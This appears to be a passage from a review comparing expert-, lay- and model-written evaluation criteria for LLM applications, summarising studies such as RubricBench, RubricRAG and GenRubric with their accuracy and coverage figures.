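In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for the same requests. The experts were five registered dietitians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. The lay users had previously received help from a dietitian, nutritionist, tutor or teaching assistant. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5.

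Each field had three requests. In nutrition, someone trying to control their blood sugar asked about a sweet breakfast cereal, a woman with Crohn's disease asked what to eat, and a 230-pound man asked which diets would help him lose weight. In mathematics, one student wanted hints on an equation, another wanted feedback on a wrong solution, and a third wanted help with the quadratic formula.

People spent about ten minutes on each request writing criteria before they had seen any answers. They then read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. The five models went through the same two stages. These criteria, slightly shortened, show how the groups differed:

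| Request | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommended cereals have under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | The answer lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | The answer assesses the cereal's added sugar in detail |
| Losing weight | The answer does not include diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | The answer gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | The answer advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
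| Quadratic formula | The answer includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | The answer starts with a brief introduction to quadratic equations | The answer states the formula correctly |

The model's rule about diets covers the same danger as the dietitian's, but developers can't apply it unless they know which diets are harmful. The dietitian's rule is easy to check but incomplete. The dietitian had to add the paleo diet and carb cycling to the list after reading answers that recommended them. A good requirement would probably state the general rule and then name examples.

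Before seeing any answers, each model wrote an average of ten criteria about dietary information, twice the dietitians' average. But the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions, such as asking about the person's dietary history, while the models and the lay users wrote none. The equivalent for a trip adviser is asking which passport the traveller holds. A model that works only from the wording of the request can easily miss such a requirement because it concerns something the user left out.

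Lay users cared more about presentation than the dietitians did. They wanted headings, bullet points and plain language, as well as food within their budget. The dietitians wrote nothing about layout or readability before reading the answers. Afterwards, they each added an average of 4.2 criteria about making answers understandable and 1.4 about layout.

### What people and models added after reading answers

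The study also offers some evidence on error-based lists, because the same people wrote criteria before and after reading answers. Experts and lay users often added criteria in response to something wrong or missing in an answer. One dietitian objected that an answer called a cereal "likely high" in sugar when it was simply high, and a lay user wanted a calorie threshold.

After reading the answers, the models mostly turned their content into criteria. For the student's equation, some answers suggested multiplying both sides by 4, and one model then required answers to identify this as the next step. This criterion would penalise other correct approaches, including one that a teacher had suggested. The difference between dietitians and models was also large for diet safety. Before reading the answers, each group had written an average of 1.2 criteria per participant about it. Afterwards,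 the dietitians added an average of 2.0 each and the models 0.2.

Some of the models' additions contradicted the experts' requirements. In one case, a student had asked for hints without the answer. A teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step, but a model added a requirement to break down the steps that followed. In another, a dietitian banned the term "glycemic index", but a model added a requirement to explain how glycemic index relates to refined grains.

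All three groups also wrote some criteria that rewarded features they had just seen in the answers, such as bulleted lists. This is a form of the criteria drift described earlier. The experts had written down their standards before seeing the answers, so the study can't show what they would have asked for if they had started with them.

The instructions may explain part of the difference between people and models. Szymanski and colleagues asked people to note what they liked, disliked or would change, but asked the models only to refine the criteria or add new ones, without mentioning errors or omissions. They kept the prompts minimal to get a baseline, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise other models' outputs, the criticisms led to 25 of their 60 requirements, so even a 2024 model could find faults when asked to.

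It is also unclear whether the experts' criteria were better or just more specific. Nobody tested whether they led to more reliable judgements, and one dietitian's threshold might not satisfy another. Szymanski and colleagues nevertheless recommend a sensible workflow in which experts write criteria before seeing outputs and return later if there is money, lay users contribute during usability tests, and models check that answers cover everything in the prompt. No one has yet tried this workflow on a real product.

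### How much generated criteria miss

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the source of the criteria affects judgements. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had preferred one answer to the other. The requests covered general chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final lists had four to six criteria.

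Language models then chose the better answer in each pair, using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one. These are the shares of correct choices for five of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
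| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. The gap between the last two columns is about 27 percentage points for most judges and is due to the criteria, the only thing that changed. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy when given just two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% when using a full rubric of its own. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics per request to 46.8% with 32.

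Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria, and the method that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had chosen. Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the generated criteria matched no human one, a share the researchers call the "hallucination rate".

That label is too harsh, because a criterion the annotators didn't write can still be sensible. If they had forgotten about visas, a generated criterion about visas would count as a hallucination. In a separate analysis of how necessary each criterion was to the request, 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human-written ones received the lowest rating, which suggests that most unmatched criteria had at least some relevance. The recall figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of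 one annotator's criteria a second would have written. In Griffin and Hauser's study of customer interviews, the average analyst found only 54% of the needs in the transcripts.

The accuracy gap is more convincing because it shows that the missing criteria changed the judge's verdicts. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. A rubric for the trip adviser could fail in the same way if it checked whether the visa advice was right for an American when the user never mentioned a nationality.

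Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The human rubric gave credit for stating this and covering a defined subset, while the generated rubric penalised the same answer for being incomplete. The gap was even larger for safety pairs, where judges chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics and at least 88% of the time with human rubrics, although there were only about 80 such pairs.

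The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs. In some pairs, the request had several unstated requirements. In others, the worse answer was more confident, better formatted or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. This selection helps explain why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

The annotators did not see the answers, so they could not tailor their criteria to the winner, which makes the gap between the two kinds of rubric more meaningful. Their rubrics also went through a review that the generated ones did not, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because having models refine their own rubrics barely changed the results. Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

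In RubricBench, a judge's own rubric was at least better than none. But on JudgeBench, another test of judging, simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, according to a survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues. A developer should therefore check that a generated list improves judgements before using it.

### A favourable result for generated requirements

Generated lists did better than expert lists in an experiment reported in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025). Fifty people submitted written ideas for software they wanted. For each idea, GPT-4 wrote a list of features from a single prompt, and a freelance specialist hired online spent up to an hour writing another. The person who had submitted the idea then rated both lists without knowing who had written them.

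People rated how well the documents matched their ideas on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's documents averaged 8.45 and the freelancers' averaged 7.35 (p = 0.002). Ratings of the freelancers' work varied more. GPT-4 was also 720 times as fast, or about five seconds per document, and cost about $0.06 instead of $100.

The difference in completeness was not statistically significant (p = 0.877), although GPT-4's documents were rated "fairly complete" more often, by 10.2 percentage points. *LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel, 2025), a post for the company that sponsored the study, claims from this that the generated documents were "10.2% more complete on average", which the experiment does not support.

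The alignment result is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4 was told to list at least 40 items and the freelancers only 20, although the average lengths were fairly close (about 38 and 33). GPT-4's document was always labelled "Document 01", so the order may have affected the ratings.

More importantly, the freelancers could not ask questions. When they tried, the researchers told them to use their best guess. Asking questions is what makes elicitation valuable, and without it the comparison tested only the ability to expand a short description. The ratings also don't measure whether an expert found something the customer hadn't considered. A customer who asks for a friendly trip adviser with good itineraries may feel that a document that never mentions visas matches the idea perfectly.

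The experiment provides good evidence that a model can write an acceptable first draft for a few cents, but little about whether that draft includes requirements the customer forgot.

### Giving the model more to work from

Models recover far more of the experts' criteria when they have relevant documents. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on due diligence, the checks companies make before a merger, purchase or major contract. For each of four tasks, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the instructions and between five and 17 documents, but not the 58 to 73 criteria that experts had already written.

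A single request to the model recovered about 78% of the experts' criteria. The share rose to about 87% when the researchers then had it search the documents clause by clause, follow each person or company from one document to another, and start from each stated fact. Each new way of searching added six to ten percentage points, while producing more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5 points. For a trip adviser, going through the itinerary by border crossing, then by traveller, then by date would probably work better than asking the same general question several times.

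These figures are much higher than RubricBench's, probably partly because the documents contained much of what the experts wanted. For example, one criterion required a summary to mention the contract's total value of $43.2 million, which a model can find by reading. On a task used to develop the method, 20% of the remaining gaps required outside knowledge. The researchers had also designed their search using experts' criteria for 16 similar tasks, so the result depends partly on earlier expert work. The same model judged which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions.

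The wider search produced 336 to 478 criteria per task, far too many for most uses. When the researchers ranked them automatically and kept the top 60, coverage fell to 35%. Yet 60 criteria could cover everything in the larger set when they were selected using the experts' list. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, so, as Karkehabadi and colleagues point out, a rare but important requirement can rank low. A travel agent who knows about transit visas could choose better than this ranking, but would have to read several hundred criteria.

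Another option is to show the model lists that experts wrote for similar requests. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, did this with health questions, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. For each question, the method finds 20 similar ones and includes the physicians' criteria for them in the prompt. These are the results for 300 conversations from HealthBench:

| | Plain prompt | With similar examples |
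|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria with no close match | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria with no close match | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that repeat each other | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Correlation with scores from physicians' criteria | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Randomly chosen examples raised the correlation only to 0.47, so most of the improvement came from using similar questions. The method gets more use out of each hour of expert work, but it needs an existing collection of expert lists to retrieve examples from, which the first team in a field will not have.

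One question came from a woman in labour at a small rural health post. With a plain prompt, the model wrote broadly sensible criteria about recognising danger signs and arranging a transfer. With similar examples, it added practical ones, such as preparing supplies for the journey. Neither list included the physicians' instructions for a prolapsed umbilical cord (to raise the hips and not push the cord back) or their warning against suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

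The physicians' list had problems too. It awarded seven points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour but deducted ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, and a single reply could easily trigger both. Experts' lists need checking for contradictions as much as generated ones do, and a model is not always wrong when its reply conflicts with an expert list.

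### Changing the model

Rubrics generated by stronger models agree somewhat better with expert rubrics. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert rubrics on 700 questions in health, finance, law and research. It used each rubric to rank answers from eight models and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5.2's rubrics, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2's.

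A much smaller model trained to write rubrics reached 0.46. During the main stage of training, it wrote several rubrics for each question, and another model used each rubric to write an answer. A rubric earned a higher reward if its answer also scored well on the other rubrics. This training needs no expert lists, but it can't reward a requirement that none of the model's own rubrics contains. The trained model's rubrics were also about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, so their advantage may come partly from including more criteria.

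Switching models can also change what the criteria mean in practice. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that a model consistently applies the rubrics it generates, but that this consistency is lost across different models. They therefore warn against generating a rubric once and using it with every model.

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) compared models on several tasks, including classifying requirements and writing specifications, and found that no model or prompting method was always best. It concludes that checking the results still requires human expertise.

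### Can a model that imagines failures replace an expert?

When Yang and colleagues collected their 60 requirements, they made the stronger assumption that GPT-4o's brainstorming about failures could simulate asking experts. They did not compare the results with a list from travel agents or other specialists.

The assumption does little harm in their own experiment because they needed only plausible requirements, so it would not matter much if the list left out transit visas. Omissions matter more to a developer who is about to release a trip adviser, because any requirement missing from the list may also be missing from the prompt and the tests.

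The evidence above makes the assumption doubtful for that second purpose. Models often gave the right topic but left out the threshold, the exception or the question to ask first. They also failed to detect requests that were impossible or lacked essential information. Experts are particularly useful here because they have seen what happens when someone guesses. For example, a travel agent who has dealt with a customer being refused boarding knows which detail the customer forgot to mention.

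However, better prompts and source documents might bring generated lists closer to expert ones. Neither Szymanski and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that asked specifically for failures or omissions, though such a prompt would target the weakness they found. Looking for missing criteria produced most of the improvement in Rubricon's generated rubrics. The due-diligence results suggest that a recent model with the right documents can recover most of what experts write. If a travel company gave the model its complaint records and the official entry rules, the model's list might come much closer to a travel agent's.

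Having people select from the generated list can remove bad requirements but cannot supply missing ones. If experts would have written 40 requirements and the model generates 25 of them, even a perfect panel leaves out 15 unless its members can add their own. Whether they think of those 15 depends on what they know, and three people who travel occasionally may approve the model's incomplete list. In the analysis of radiation software described earlier, models added 79 failures to the experts' list, but only three were high-risk.

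A direct test would not be difficult. Two travel agents and a model could each write a list from the same description of the trip adviser, and a third travel agent could match the items without knowing who wrote them. The overlap between the two agents' lists would show how much agreement to expect between experts. The model's list would be a fair substitute for an expert's if it overlapped with each agent's list about as much as those two overlapped with each other, and missed no more of the serious failures. Until someone runs such a test, the model's list is better treated as a first draft that an expert adds to as well as approves, because the model's knowledge of travel comes from text and not from working in the field.

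### The routes side by side

The table below compares the main methods of producing a list. **E** marks a cell supported by an experiment or measurement in at least one study, and **A** marks a cell supported by argument. The figures come from different tasks, so they are more useful for seeing each method's strengths than for ranking the methods.

| Route | Coverage | Specificity | Conditional and rare cases | Cost | Typical blind spot |
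|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before seeing outputs | Strong on substance, weak on presentation (E) | High, with thresholds and professional standards (E) | Good for cases they have met (A) | $100 for up to an hour's work (E) | Things they do out of habit and never mention (A) |
| Lay users | Mainly clarity, layout and practical needs (E) | Low on technical points (E) | Mostly their own circumstances (A) | Low if combined with usability tests (A) | Errors that only an expert would notice (A) |
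| Hazard analysis by people | Each of two analysts missed over a quarter of their combined list (E) | Depends on how detailed the design is (A) | Good, because it doesn't rely on past cases (A) | 10 to 12 hours per analysis (E) | Anything outside the chosen boundary (A) |
| Error analysis by people | Only faults that appear in the outputs they read (A) | High, because criteria respond to concrete faults (E) | Poor for rare cases unless the requests target them (A) | Rises with the number of outputs (A) | Requirements that the current system meets by luck (A) |
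| Model with a plain prompt | 26% to 54% of human criteria on hard requests (E) | Low, often repeating the request (E) | Often misses unstated conditions (E) | About $0.06 per list (E) | Impossible requests and missing information (E) |
| Model with documents or similar expert lists | About 59% of physicians' criteria in one study and 87% of due-diligence criteria in another (E) | Higher than with a plain prompt (E) | Automatic ranking may discard rare items (A) | Cheap to run, but someone has to supply the material (A) | Knowledge that the material doesn't contain (E) |
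| Generated list, selected by people | No wider than the generated list (A) | Unchanged unless people also rewrite the items (A) | 21 of the 39 requirements that people selected were conditional (E) | Up to 20 minutes per person (E) | Needs that neither the model nor the panel thinks of (A) |
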